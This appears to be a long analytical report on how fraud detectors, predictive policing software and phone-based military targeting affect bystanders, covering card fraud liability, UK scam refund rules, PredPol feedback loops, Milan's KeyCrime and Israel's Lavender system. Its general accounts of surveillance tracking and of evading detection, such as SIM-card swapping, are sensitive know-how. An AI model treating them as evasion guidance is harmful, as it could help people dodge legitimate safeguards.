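Gerdes and colleagues note that American consumers face a limited risk of loss from card fraud if they check their statements and report problems. The card networks' rules determine whether the bank or the merchant bears the remaining losses. Since October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal has generally had to bear the loss when someone uses a counterfeit of a chip card there. If the shop has a chip terminal, the bank that issued the card usually pays. For a fraudulent remote purchase, the bank usually takes the money back from the merchant, often after the goods have been sent, unless the merchant used an approved extra identity check.

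When fraud moved online, these rules would have moved much of the loss from banks to online merchants, though this is an inference because the Federal Reserve survey did not cover who ultimately bore it. Merchants can also pass on losses by raising prices. Creti and Verdier (2011), in *Fraud, Investments and Liability Regimes in Payment Platforms*, show mathematically that liability rules alter the prices a card network charges the two sides it serves, so people who never suffer fraud may pay for some of it.

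Who is liable for fraud also affects how many honest payments fail. Suppose a merchant buys an item for $90 and sells it for $100. Refusing an honest customer loses $10, and accepting a fraudster loses $90. The threshold rule A / (A + M) gives 10 / (10 + 90), so the merchant should refuse any order with more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent, even though nearly nine in ten orders just above that threshold are honest. If the bank had to cover the fraud, the merchant would have no financial reason to refuse any order. The merchant's calculation leaves out the harm to honest buyers who are refused. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of fraud detection in online shopping, lists that harm alongside the harm that missed fraud does to sellers and the platform.

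### Did false refusals rise online?

Honest shoppers would have had more payments refused only if banks or merchants became stricter, because more fraud does not by itself raise the false positive rate. Banks and merchants had good reason to become stricter after 2015, but the Federal Reserve survey cannot show whether they did, because it leaves out payments that a bank denied.

People in the industry often quote an estimate by the research company Javelin that wrongly refused sales came to $118 billion, compared with $9 billion of actual card fraud. The estimate is worth following up but isn't reliable enough to use as a measurement. It also dates from 2015, too early to show the effect of the move to chip cards.

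Wedge and colleagues measured wrong flags at one bank. They compared BBVA's existing detector with a new model that also used each card's history, on 1.852 million payments. They first set thresholds to catch about 89% of frauds, then adjusted the new model's threshold to give more weight to large payments:

| Detector | Honest payments flagged | Frauds missed | Estimated cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
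| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
| New model, all payments weighted equally | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| New model, large payments weighted more | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

The existing system flagged about 16% of the honest payments in the test, but BBVA can't have been refusing that share of all honest payments. The test used only cards with at least one fraudulent payment, and an analyst may clear a flagged payment. If the bank had flagged 16% of all honest payments, it would have flagged about 145 million in three years to catch some 100,000 frauds.

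The last two rows show that the best threshold depends on whose losses the bank counts. Giving more weight to large payments saved BBVA about €423,000 but flagged almost 80,000 more honest payments, so the bank saved €5.30 for each additional wrong flag. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the wrongly blocked sales would go through on a second try and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on the rest. For payments averaging €157, the bank would lose about €1.40 per wrong flag. This estimate leaves out the shop's lost sale and the customer's trouble. If together they exceed €5.30 per wrong flag, the threshold that is cheaper for the bank is worse overall.

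Even with the stricter threshold, the new model wrongly flagged 54% fewer payments than BBVA's system and missed about as many frauds. As with spam filters, a better detector can spare bystanders without letting more fraud through. The test was a single snapshot, so it doesn't show whether false refusals were rising.

### Payments that victims make themselves

A fraudster can avoid the checks on stolen cards by persuading the account's owner to send the money. In Britain this is called an authorised push payment (APP) scam. The victim might transfer savings to someone posing as the bank's fraud team. The payment looks legitimate because the account's owner makes it, on their usual phone and with the correct password.

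Refunds for these scams used to depend on a voluntary code. Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required banks and other payment firms to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five working days. The sending bank may deduct up to £100, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The rules exclude customers who were grossly careless, disputes over unsatisfactory goods, payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and most transfers between a person's own accounts. Banks can't apply the deduction or the carelessness exclusion to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves.

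Making the receiving bank pay half was the biggest change. Stolen money usually goes first to a "mule" account, which a criminal uses to pass it on. Previously, the bank holding that account had little financial reason to look for it.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, estimates that the value of these scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. Among the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size, the rate fell by between 52% and 94%. That suggests the new incentive worked, although unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluation had no comparison group. The estimate also leaves out scams that victims took more than six months to report, which include many investment frauds.

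Victims recovered 65% of their losses from their banks, up from 54%. The regulator's figures are higher. PSR (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the money in the first 18 months, and a PSR statement gives 97% for claims within the rules. The figures differ mainly because they leave out different things. Almost a third of the 438,300 claims in those 18 months fell outside the rules.

Some of the fraud may have moved to payments the rules don't cover. Consumers' losses on scam payments sent abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. If the rules caused all of that increase, it offset more than half of the £73 million gain, but Frontier Economics could not determine how much of it they caused. Losses on payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, but they had been growing before the rules.

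The evidence that fraudsters adapt is more direct. A 2025 study by Balasubramaniam, Mosk and Uettwiller, cited by Frontier Economics, examined 1.19 million posts on criminal forums and found more discussion of ways around anti-fraud technology after firms deployed it. One payment firm said fraudsters respond to a new control "within a couple of days".

Artificial intelligence has probably made impersonation easier, and Frontier Economics gives this as one reason scams might have grown without the rule, but it did not measure the effect. Losses to impersonation scams fell after April 2023. One bank reported that scams by people posing as the bank fell by more than 70% after it added new detection rules and a notice in its app that tells customers whether the bank is really on the phone. The notice can expose a caller who imitates a bank employee's voice perfectly, and it does not delay payments.

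### Held payments and frozen accounts

Other controls affect honest customers. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Another increased its weekly alerts by 207% and the value of fraud it prevented by 193%. Both roughly tripled, so the share of alerts that were correct probably changed little, and alerts on honest payments would have roughly tripled too. The firm did not report false alarms, so this is an inference. An alert also doesn't always delay a payment.

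Firms gave Frontier Economics no comparable figures on false positives, payments held or genuine payments delayed, so the evidence that delays increased comes mainly from interviews and surveys. One firm said it held more payments after the rule began, but that genuine payments now set off fewer checks.

Few figures are available. One provider of payments made directly from bank accounts reported that the share of customers who completed a payment fell by about ten percentage points after a bank required a card reader for first payments to a merchant. Some of the abandoned payments may have been scams, but many were probably ordinary purchases.

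Honest customers can also be flagged because they resemble a likely victim rather than a likely fraudster. One firm said it focused on elderly customers with large balances and people who were "not very tech savvy". An older customer paying a builder may therefore face more questions than a younger one making the same payment. Some customers welcome the extra questions, and the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with banks, has received relatively few complaints about delays.

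Freezing an account can do much more harm than refusing one payment, because the owner may be unable to pay rent or buy food. Banks have reason to act fast because mules pass money on quickly, and sending banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims. But someone who innocently sells a phone to a fraudster, and receives a victim's money for it, can look just like a mule. A consumer group described a woman with very limited mobility who suffered when her bank restricted the online banking she relied on. Frontier Economics judged the risk of banks wrongly shutting people out to be limited, partly because several large firms said they expected no material effect, but it had no count of honest people whose accounts were frozen.

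In Brazil, Pix users have been able to contest fraud markers on their accounts since September 2026, according to *PixSim*. Successful appeals could provide a minimum count of wrongly marked accounts, because each would identify a probable error and some affected people would never appeal.

The missing figures could change whether Britain's rule shows a net benefit. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule costs firms £44 million to £56 million a year in fraud prevention and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If it adds the likely fall in scams that victims have yet to report, and attributes the whole rise in scam payments abroad to the rule, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Neither calculation includes the time that honest customers lose. If each wrongly delayed payment cost a customer £5, 1.6 million such delays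 a year would cancel the £8 million gain. Both calculations also omit the distress that the rule spares people and any growth in fraud that it prevented, so the true benefit could be higher or lower.

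## Predictive policing and where crime and suspicion move

When chip cards made counterfeiting harder, thieves began using stolen card numbers online. Burglars and robbers might similarly move elsewhere when police forecast where they will strike, which would increase crime in places without a forecast. One large trial of extra patrols suggests that theft shifts in this way, but there is very little evidence that offenders react to the forecasts themselves. Forecasts can also burden bystanders even when offenders don't adapt, because officers record more crime in the places they visit, and forecasts based on those records can send them back to the same places.

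### Forecasts about places and people

A place-based forecast flags small areas where crime seems likely. PredPol, a program that more than 50 American police departments used at its height, learned its forecasts from past incidents. It borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others more likely for a while:

1. The program divides a city into boxes. In Los Angeles, each was 500 feet (about 150 metres) square.
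2. For each box, it estimates a constant background rate of crime and adds a temporary increase for every recent incident there.
3. It ranks the boxes and flags the highest ones for the next shift.
4. Officers patrol the flagged boxes when they have time.
5. The department adds any new incidents to the data, and the program updates its estimates.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for the second step:

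expected crimes per day = μ + the sum, over past incidents, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the incident)

Here μ is the background rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that one incident sets off, and ω is the speed at which its effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.02, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds 0.027 and another ten days ago adds 0.011, so the box's expected crimes rise from 0.02 to 0.058 a day. That is nearly triple the background rate, but the box would still have no crime on about 94 out of 100 such days.

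When predictive policing software flags a box on a map, the flag applies to everyone in it. The bystanders are residents, shop workers and passers-by whom officers may stop although they have done nothing wrong. If offenders avoid the flagged boxes, the people they rob elsewhere are bystanders too.

In 2013, Chicago's police began a pilot of a person-based forecast, the "Strategic Subjects List". It named the people whom a model put at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence, and police referred them to local commanders. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* describes one of them, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record. He learned he was on the list when an officer came to his home and warned him not to commit any more crimes. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) found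 that people on the list were no less likely to be victims of a shooting than similar people who weren't, but police were more likely to arrest them for one. This may be because the list identified some real gunmen, or because detectives used it to look for suspects.

### When patrols create the records

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran PredPol's published algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Surveys suggest that Americans of all races use drugs at similar rates, but the algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, where police had recorded most of the drug crime. When Lum and Isaac assumed that the extra patrols would find more drug crime, the algorithm kept selecting the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved further from the estimated pattern of drug use.

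Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes PredPol's reply that it left drug crime out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good defence of the product. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum points out that the Oakland data came from the police's crime reports, not just from arrests. But people rarely report their own drug purchases to the police, so even crime reports depend heavily on where officers look.

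Ensign and colleagues explain the loop with an urn model. One officer patrols two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. In the model, her patrols don't change where people commit crimes.

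If the two areas have equal crime, the mix of balls in the urn never comes to reflect that. Suppose past policing has left 80 red balls and 20 black ones. A's long-run share of the patrols is then random, but it averages 80% and is very unlikely to fall below 70%. On average, the feedback preserves the old imbalance without enlarging it.

If crime rates differ at all between two areas, the one with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In Ensign and colleagues' example, an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. B has only 52% of the crime, but its share of the patrols approaches 100%. Retraining then leaves the forecast unchanged, because all the new data come from B.

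But "eventually" can mean a very long time. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, B would typically reach 60% of the balls only after about 14,000 recorded crimes, which would take this officer more than 350 years. A program that discards old records can get there much sooner, because records from the neglected area disappear and few new ones replace them. Ensign and colleagues used estimates of drug use in two Oakland districts to simulate an urn in which each ball had a 1% chance of vanishing every day. The busier district had 56.7% of the drug use, but over 1,000 simulated days its share of the patrols climbed towards 100%. When they simulated PredPol itself for a year at a time, its forecasts varied widely from run to run and didn't settle at the right level.

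Public crime reports weaken the loop, because a victim can report a burglary whether or not an officer was nearby. If reported crimes have the same weight as those officers discover, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier district 59.9% of the patrols, only about three percentage points too many. This assumes that people in both districts report crime equally well and that patrols don't affect how much they report.

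Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the data by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. If officers spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, the department keeps 10% of the crimes they discover in A and 90% of those in B. Areas with equal crime then add equally to the data. In the simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the true crime rates.

### Arrests in Los Angeles

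*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports the best evidence from real patrols, a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers were randomly assigned a map of 20 boxes from either PredPol's algorithm or a human analyst, without knowing which. Both maps were meant to prevent burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used data on reported crimes.

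Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on the two kinds of day. They found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of the people arrested. Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions on algorithm days and slightly lower in the third. Inside the flagged boxes, however, officers made about twice as many arrests when the algorithm had chosen the boxes. Those boxes also had more crime, so Brantingham and colleagues calculated arrests as a share of crimes:

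| Division | Analyst's boxes | Algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 14.9% | 8.5% |
| North Hollywood | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Southwest | 10.3% | 10.7% |

Only the difference in Foothill is statistically significant, and it favours the algorithm. This is decent evidence that the algorithm didn't prompt officers to make arrests on weaker grounds than an analyst's map would have. The arrest data are less informative about bystanders, because they omit innocent people whom officers stop, search and release. Brantingham and colleagues think a hidden rise in stops is improbable, since arrests per stop would have had to fall to keep total arrests level. But arrests per stop would fall if the additional stops were mostly of innocent people.

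The trial was also badly suited to finding a slow feedback loop. The algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions and could draw on the same crime records, so any distortion from one day's patrols could affect both maps. The urn model would predict only weak feedback anyway when most records come from victims. And the comparison was with analysts, whose own maps may send officers to the same neighbourhoods year after year. (Brantingham and Mohler were also among PredPol's founders.)

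According to Brantingham and colleagues, crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. Some summaries make the effect seem more certain. CrimeSolutions, for example, describes 7.4% as the reduction compared with patrols that followed the analysts' maps.

The Markup (2021) later obtained forecasts that PredPol had given to police. They rarely flagged whiter and better-off neighbourhoods, some of which went years without a single forecast. Singal, in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims (Unlocked)*, disputes that this shows bias. The pattern alone can't show whether the forecasts were biased, because even a perfectly accurate burglary forecast would be uneven if burglary were. Either way, if officers treat a flagged area as a reason to stop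 people, the stops would fall mostly on bystanders in poorer, less white neighbourhoods.

### Does crime move away from patrols?

Researchers know much more about how offenders react to patrols than to forecasts. In "hot spots" policing, a department sends extra officers to the few streets with the most crime, whether or not software chose them. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small. Where researchers also measured crime nearby, it was more likely to fall than to rise. Braga and Weisburd (2020) quote a similar conclusion from the US National Academies.

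Crime might fall nearby because many offences depend on a particular place or a brief opportunity, and an offender who misses the chance doesn't look for another. But many of the studies could easily have missed displacement. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, point out that the median study had fewer than 30 hot spots in each group, and some looked only one or two blocks away. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) makes much the same criticism. Studies that looked only that close would have missed a burglar who moved to another district.

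Blattman and colleagues therefore worked with the city of Bogotá on a far larger trial in 2016. From 1,919 streets with security problems, they randomly chose 756 for extra patrols. For eight months, officers spent about 169 minutes a day on these streets, up from 92, without any new recruits. Some streets also got better lighting and cleaning. The researchers then used crime records for all 136,984 streets in the city to see how crime changed elsewhere.

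They estimated that the two measures together prevented about 100 crimes on the streets that received them, but that reported crime across the whole city rose by about 800, or 2%. Chance could explain both figures. The data seem to rule out a citywide fall of more than 2% to 3%, and even that would be a small benefit from doubling patrols in hundreds of places.

Property crimes rose by an estimated 990, while violent crimes fell by 177. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them is. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who wants money will try a nearby street, while someone who is kept from starting a fight won't go elsewhere to have one.

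Residents would barely notice displacement on this scale. If the 990 property crimes were spread evenly over the 77,848 streets outside the experiment but within 250 metres of it, there would be one extra crime for every 79 streets in eight months. A trial with 30 hot spots could not detect such a change, even though the total is large enough to cancel the benefit.

*Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) reports that the 2021 published version of the Bogotá study found marginally significant displacement of property crime and no significant displacement of violent crime. It adds that standard significance tests may be unreliable when so many streets can affect each other. The trial gives good reason to doubt that displacement is always negligible, but it doesn't prove that thieves moved. If they did, they were probably reacting to officers they could see, which they could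 do without knowing about any forecast.

### Robbers and forecasts in Milan

A police experiment in Milan comes closer to testing whether robbers adapt to forecasts. From January 2008, the Polizia, one of the city's two police forces, used a program called KeyCrime to forecast robberies of shops, banks and other businesses. Staff entered descriptions from victims and camera footage, and the software helped them link robberies by the same group and predict its next target. The other force, the Carabinieri, patrolled without these forecasts until 2010. The two forces divided Milan into three sectors. The Carabinieri covered one sector at a time, and the forces rotated about every six hours.

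Mastrobuoni (2019), in *Crime is Terribly Revealing*, used this rotation as a natural experiment. KeyCrime has little to go on until a group has committed its first robbery, so it should help only with later ones. Data for 2008 and 2009 show this pattern:

| | Polizia (forecasts) | Carabinieri (no forecasts) |
|---|---|---|
| First robberies solved | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| Later robberies solved | 15.0% | 5.6% |
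| Share of all first robberies | 72% | 28% |
| Share of all later robberies | 76% | 24% |

The first two rows show that the forecasts probably worked, and the last two test whether robbers adapted. A robber who understood the system would have waited until the Carabinieri were covering the target's sector. The Carabinieri's share of later robberies would then have been higher than their share of first robberies, but it was slightly lower. The Polizia collected the data and may have missed some robberies in Carabinieri sectors in 2008, but the share was also lower in 2009. The hauls were not larger in Carabinieri sectors either, though they might have been if the most capable robbers had chosen to work there.

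Mastrobuoni also looked for displacement on a larger scale. Bank robberies in Milan fell from about 1.4 to 0.5 a month per 100,000 people between 2008 and 2011. They did not rise in the surrounding province, and other crimes in the area, which were already increasing, did not increase faster. These trends are weaker evidence than the rotation because many other things can affect crime in a city.

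The robbers may not have known about KeyCrime. Even if they did, changing their habits would have cost them money, since groups that varied the type of business they robbed tended to take less. In a separate study, Mastrobuoni also found no evidence that criminals exploited police shift changes, when the chance of solving a robbery falls by 30%.

There is almost no direct evidence that offenders adapt to police forecasts. A careful test in Milan found no such adaptation, but it covered only commercial robbers up to mid-2011. In Project Syndicate's *Do Algorithms Help to Reduce Crime?*, Mastrobuoni suggests that wider use of predictive policing software may eventually lead criminals to become less consistent.

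KeyCrime's instructions to patrols described suspects by age, height, clothing and vehicle, along with a likely neighbourhood and time of day. If robbers became less consistent, these descriptions would become vaguer and more innocent people would match them, so bystanders could suffer even without a deliberate change of policy. Courts acquitted only one of the nearly 100 people arrested in 2008 and 2009, so wrongful arrests seem to have been rare. Mastrobuoni had no data on people whom officers stopped and let go.

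### How better targeting can raise crime

Targeting can backfire even if offenders don't move. In *Against Prediction*, a 2007 book on profiling, Harcourt argues that concentrating police on a group with a high crime rate can increase total crime if that group responds less to policing than everyone else. People outside the group notice that police are paying them less attention, and some start to offend.

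Suppose a minority group has 20,000 members, of whom 10% carry something illegal, and the majority has 80,000, of whom 5% do. Police make 10,000 searches. At first they search both groups at the same rate, and then they move 2,000 searches from the majority to the minority:

| | Equal search rates | Minority targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Minority members searched | 10% | 20% |
| Majority members searched | 10% | 7.5% |
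| Minority offending rate | 10% | 9.5% |
| Majority offending rate | 5% | 5.5% |
| Total offenders | 6,000 | 6,300 |
| Searches that find an offender | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Innocent minority members searched | 1,800 | 3,620 |
| Innocent majority members searched | 7,600 | 5,670 |

Police precision has risen from 6.0% to 7.1%, but there are 300 more offenders. Innocent members of the minority are now twice as likely to be searched. Shalizi, in a review of Harcourt's book, notes that offenders don't need to consciously plan or coordinate for this to happen. The same arithmetic applies if the groups are neighbourhoods and the searches are patrols.

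Whether targeting reduces total offending depends on how strongly each group responds to changes in searches. In the example, each search that police move prevents 0.05 offences in the minority and allows 0.2 in the majority. If the responses were reversed, total offenders would fall to 5,700. Harcourt argues that the targeted group responds less because its members may have fewer legal ways to earn a living. That is plausible, but *Against Prediction* acknowledges that the available data on police searches don't measure how each group responds. Moskos, another reviewer, found the argument intriguing "but more as theory than as practice". The argument shows that a rising hit rate doesn't prove that targeting works, but not that targeting usually fails.

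### When reducing crime means equal error rates

Harcourt's argument is about whom police should search. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, ask how a court or other adjudicator should treat the evidence against people from different groups to minimize crime. In their model, each person weighs the gain from a crime against the legal alternative and the risk of punishment. One group may offend more because its members have worse job prospects.

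What deters people in this model is the added risk of punishment that comes from committing the crime:

deterrent = detection rate − false positive rate

A higher false positive rate weakens deterrence because punishing innocent people reduces the reward for staying innocent. If a court convicted everyone, the threat of conviction would deter no one.

Suppose the evidence against a person can be weak, medium or strong:

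| Evidence | Guilty people | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 70% |
| Medium | 30% | 25% |
| Strong | 60% | 5% |

Convicting only on strong evidence gives a deterrent of 60 − 5, or 55 percentage points. Convicting on medium evidence too gives 90 − 30, or 60 points, so it results in less crime. In general, the court should convict whenever the evidence is more common among the guilty than among the innocent. That comparison depends only on the evidence, so the best rule is the same for both groups and gives them the same detection and false positive rates.

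Suppose instead that the court uses group crime rates and convicts anyone with at least a 20% probability of guilt. If 20% of one group and 5% of the other are guilty, medium evidence implies a 23% probability of guilt in the first group but only 6% in the second. The court therefore convicts on medium evidence only in the first group, so it punishes 30% of innocent people there, compared with 5% in the second. The deterrent in the second group falls to 55 points, and its crime rate can rise. Taking a person's group into account does nothing to improve her incentives, because she can't choose which group she belongs to.

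Equal error rates can still be very high. The best rule in this example punishes 30% of innocent people in both groups, because the adjudicator's only aim is to reduce crime. A court that also cared about harm to innocent people might well require strong evidence. The result depends on the evidence being equally informative about both groups. If police files on one group are less reliable, the rule that minimises crime will generally produce different error rates for the two groups.

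Jung and colleagues extend the model to police who inspect groups at different rates. The best rule then equalises error rates among the people inspected, but not among everyone. If police inspect 40% of one group and 10% of the other, and the false positive rate among innocent people they inspect is 30%, then 12% of all innocent people in the first group are wrongly punished and 3% in the second. An audit that can calculate error rates only for inspected people could find no difference between the groups, even though innocent people in the first are four times as likely to be wrongly punished. Error rates also miss part of the burden when a classifier is harder for one group to game than for another.

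The extension also supports a version of Harcourt's warning. Police who want to maximize successful inspections will keep moving officers to the group with more crime until both groups offend at the same rate. Jung and colleagues prove that, if the groups differ in a particular simple way, this division of officers minimizes the overall crime rate when each increase in deterrence reduces crime less than the one before, and maximizes it when each increase reduces crime more. Nobody has shown which case describes real cities.

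### Hit rates and legal limits

Even a forecast that is better than guessing can be wrong nearly every time, because serious crime is rare in any one small area on any one day. Sankin and Mattu (2023), in *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, checked 23,631 forecasts that PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, had produced for Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a later report of the predicted type of crime, a hit rate below 0.5%. Deterrence is unlikely to explain the low rate, because they examined forecasts for places that police hadn't patrolled.

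Patrols guided by known robbers' past habits can do better than random ones. Mastrobuoni estimated that officers in Milan who watched a predicted type of target in the predicted neighbourhood for a whole shift, several days running, had about a 12.5% chance of being in the right place at the right time, compared with about 0.6% for random patrols.

A low hit rate harms bystanders most when officers treat a forecast as evidence against the people they find in the area. A hit rate of 0.5% means that 199 of every 200 forecasts are not followed by the predicted crime. If officers use forecasts only to choose which streets to patrol, most of those errors do little harm.

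Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. A system like KeyCrime, which starts from robberies that have happened, would probably be allowed. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, so it does little about feedback from patrols.

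The United States has no national ban on predictive policing. Chicago retired its list in 2019, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, one of the first cities to use PredPol, banned predictive policing the same year. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, but some of its engineers and patents went to SoundThinking, which sells its own software for directing patrols.

British police still use software to forecast both where crime will happen and who may commit it. Amnesty International UK's *Automated Racism* (2025) found that 32 forces had used place-based systems and 11 person-based ones. In August 2025, the government announced plans for a live crime map of England and Wales by 2030, which would use AI to combine the locations of past incidents with criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders.

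## Military targeting by mobile phone in Afghanistan and Gaza

American forces in Afghanistan and Israeli forces in Gaza have both used mobile phones to help decide whom to strike and where. A mistake can kill whoever is holding the phone and everyone else in the house, whereas a wrong police forecast usually sends a patrol to a quiet street. Taliban leaders reportedly responded by shuffling their SIM cards, which mostly put other fighters at risk. The bystanders more at risk were people who borrowed or inherited a phone, often from someone who may not have been trying to evade anything. In Gaza, an Israeli officer also described lowering the threshold for suspicion because the army was running out of targets, not because militants had become harder to find.

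### From a person to a phone to a strike

A SIM card is the small removable chip that tells a phone network which customer is calling. People can move it to another handset, and tracking equipment can follow either the card or the handset. To strike a person by phone, an army has to make several connections:

1. Analysts link a name to a card or handset, using intercepted calls, voices and contacts.
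2. Equipment locates the device. Ordinary phone masts give only a rough position. The Intercept (2014) describes a more precise American method, in which a drone carries a device that acts as a false phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it, and it places them to within 30 feet (about 9 metres).
3. Officers assume that the person holding the device is the person on their list.
4. An aircraft or a raiding party attacks that position.

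The assumption about who is holding the device can fail in several ways:

| What happens to the phone | Who is newly in danger | Is it evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters swap cards with each other | Another fighter and anyone near him | Yes |
| A fighter gives his phone to a civilian as a decoy | The civilian and anyone nearby | Yes |
| A fighter lends his phone to his wife, unaware that anyone is tracking it | His wife and anyone nearby | No |
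| A fighter buys a new phone and gives the old one away | The new owner and anyone nearby | Possibly |
| A fighter switches his phone off | Nobody | Possibly |

More accurate equipment doesn't help with the first four, because it only locates more precisely a phone that the wrong person is carrying.

### Shuffled SIM cards in Afghanistan

The Intercept's main source was an anonymous former drone operator with Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the part of the US military that hunts senior militants. He described a process in which officials approved a list of people, analysts linked phones to the names, and drones looked for the phones. This detector was closer to a hand-written rule than a learned classifier. He said almost 90% of the strikes and night raids he worked on in Afghanistan started with signals intelligence, mainly phone tracking.

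According to the operator, some targets had as many as 16 SIM cards linked to them. He said some Taliban leaders knew how the Americans were finding them, so at meetings they would put all their cards in a bag, mix them up and hand them out again to confuse the Americans.

If ten men swap SIM cards at random, a particular card has a one in ten chance of going back to its owner. A strike that targets that card will probably hit the wrong man, but he will still be a Taliban fighter if everyone at the meeting was. The swap endangers a bystander only if a card ends up with someone who isn't a fighter, such as a hired driver at the meeting or a cousin who later borrows a fighter's phone.

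Swapping could also harm civilians even if every card stays with a fighter. Commanders may accept a greater risk to civilians when they think they are attacking a senior leader. If a foot soldier is carrying the leader's card, that greater risk falls on his family and neighbours, and the attackers gain much less than they expected. The Intercept gives no example of this, so it remains a possibility.

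Other targets didn't know that anyone was tracking their phones, and lent them, with the SIM card inside, to friends, wives and children. This wasn't adaptation, but it put bystanders in the target's place, whereas the deliberate trick, in the operator's account, mainly moved the danger between fighters.

The evidence that targets adapted is fairly good for such a secret subject. Brandon Bryant, a former Air Force drone crew member who spoke under his own name, also said that targets had learned to throw away SIM cards or move them to new phones. Documents that Edward Snowden took from the National Security Agency (NSA) confirm the tracking technology, though not the swapping. Schneier, a security expert, points out in *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* that the method also fails if the target turns the phone off, which doesn't put a bystander in the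 target's place.

It is much less clear whether the Americans changed their rules in response. The operator said a strike needed at least two sources of intelligence, but that both often relied on NSA data. In Yemen, where JSOC had almost no informants, he said the two sources were usually the phone signal and the drone's camera. The camera can confirm that a man is where the phone is, but it may not show who he is. If the camera is aimed using the phone signal, it isn't an independent check on his identity.

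Delay made this worse. The operator said it could take 18 months or longer to get from gathering intelligence to a strike in Yemen, long enough for a phone to change hands. The president's approval for each target had to be renewed after 60 days, and the operator thought this deadline made commanders more willing to strike when an opportunity came, even with civilians nearby.

The White House disputed that a phone alone could get someone killed. Its spokeswoman, Caitlin Hayden, said that "our assessments are not based on a single piece of information". She wouldn't say whether strikes ever went ahead without human sources. President Obama had said in 2013 that a strike should take place only with "near-certainty" that it would not kill or injure civilians.

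The former operator was sure that phone tracking had killed innocent people, but he gave no number. The Intercept also quotes a Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimate that American drones had killed at least 273 civilians in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under Obama. That total covers every kind of mistake, as well as civilians who died beside a correctly identified target. Nobody has published a count of people who died because they were holding someone else's phone, or compared such deaths before and after the Taliban began mixing SIM cards.

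### How Lavender scored people in Gaza

Israel's system in Gaza went further, because software helped decide who was a target as well as where to find him. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets.

Before the war, the officers said, the army marked only senior militants for killing at home, and an officer had to check the evidence on each one. After Hamas and its allies killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army decided that any member of Hamas's armed wing could be a target, whatever his rank. The list grew from dozens to tens of thousands, and the army had not routinely kept track of junior members. Lavender, a detector that learned from data, filled the gap:

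1. Its developers trained it on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.
2. It looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people.
3. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
4. Officers chose a threshold, and people above it became potential targets.
5. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men's phones and alerted an officer when one of them seemed to have gone home.

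Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive unlabeled learning". The training data contain known militants and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has confirmed, so the software learns to identify militants without a reliable set of innocent people for comparison. Human Rights Watch says this relies heavily on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too harsh a description of the method in general, because staff can check a sample of its results by hand, but without such checks nobody can tell how often it is wrong.

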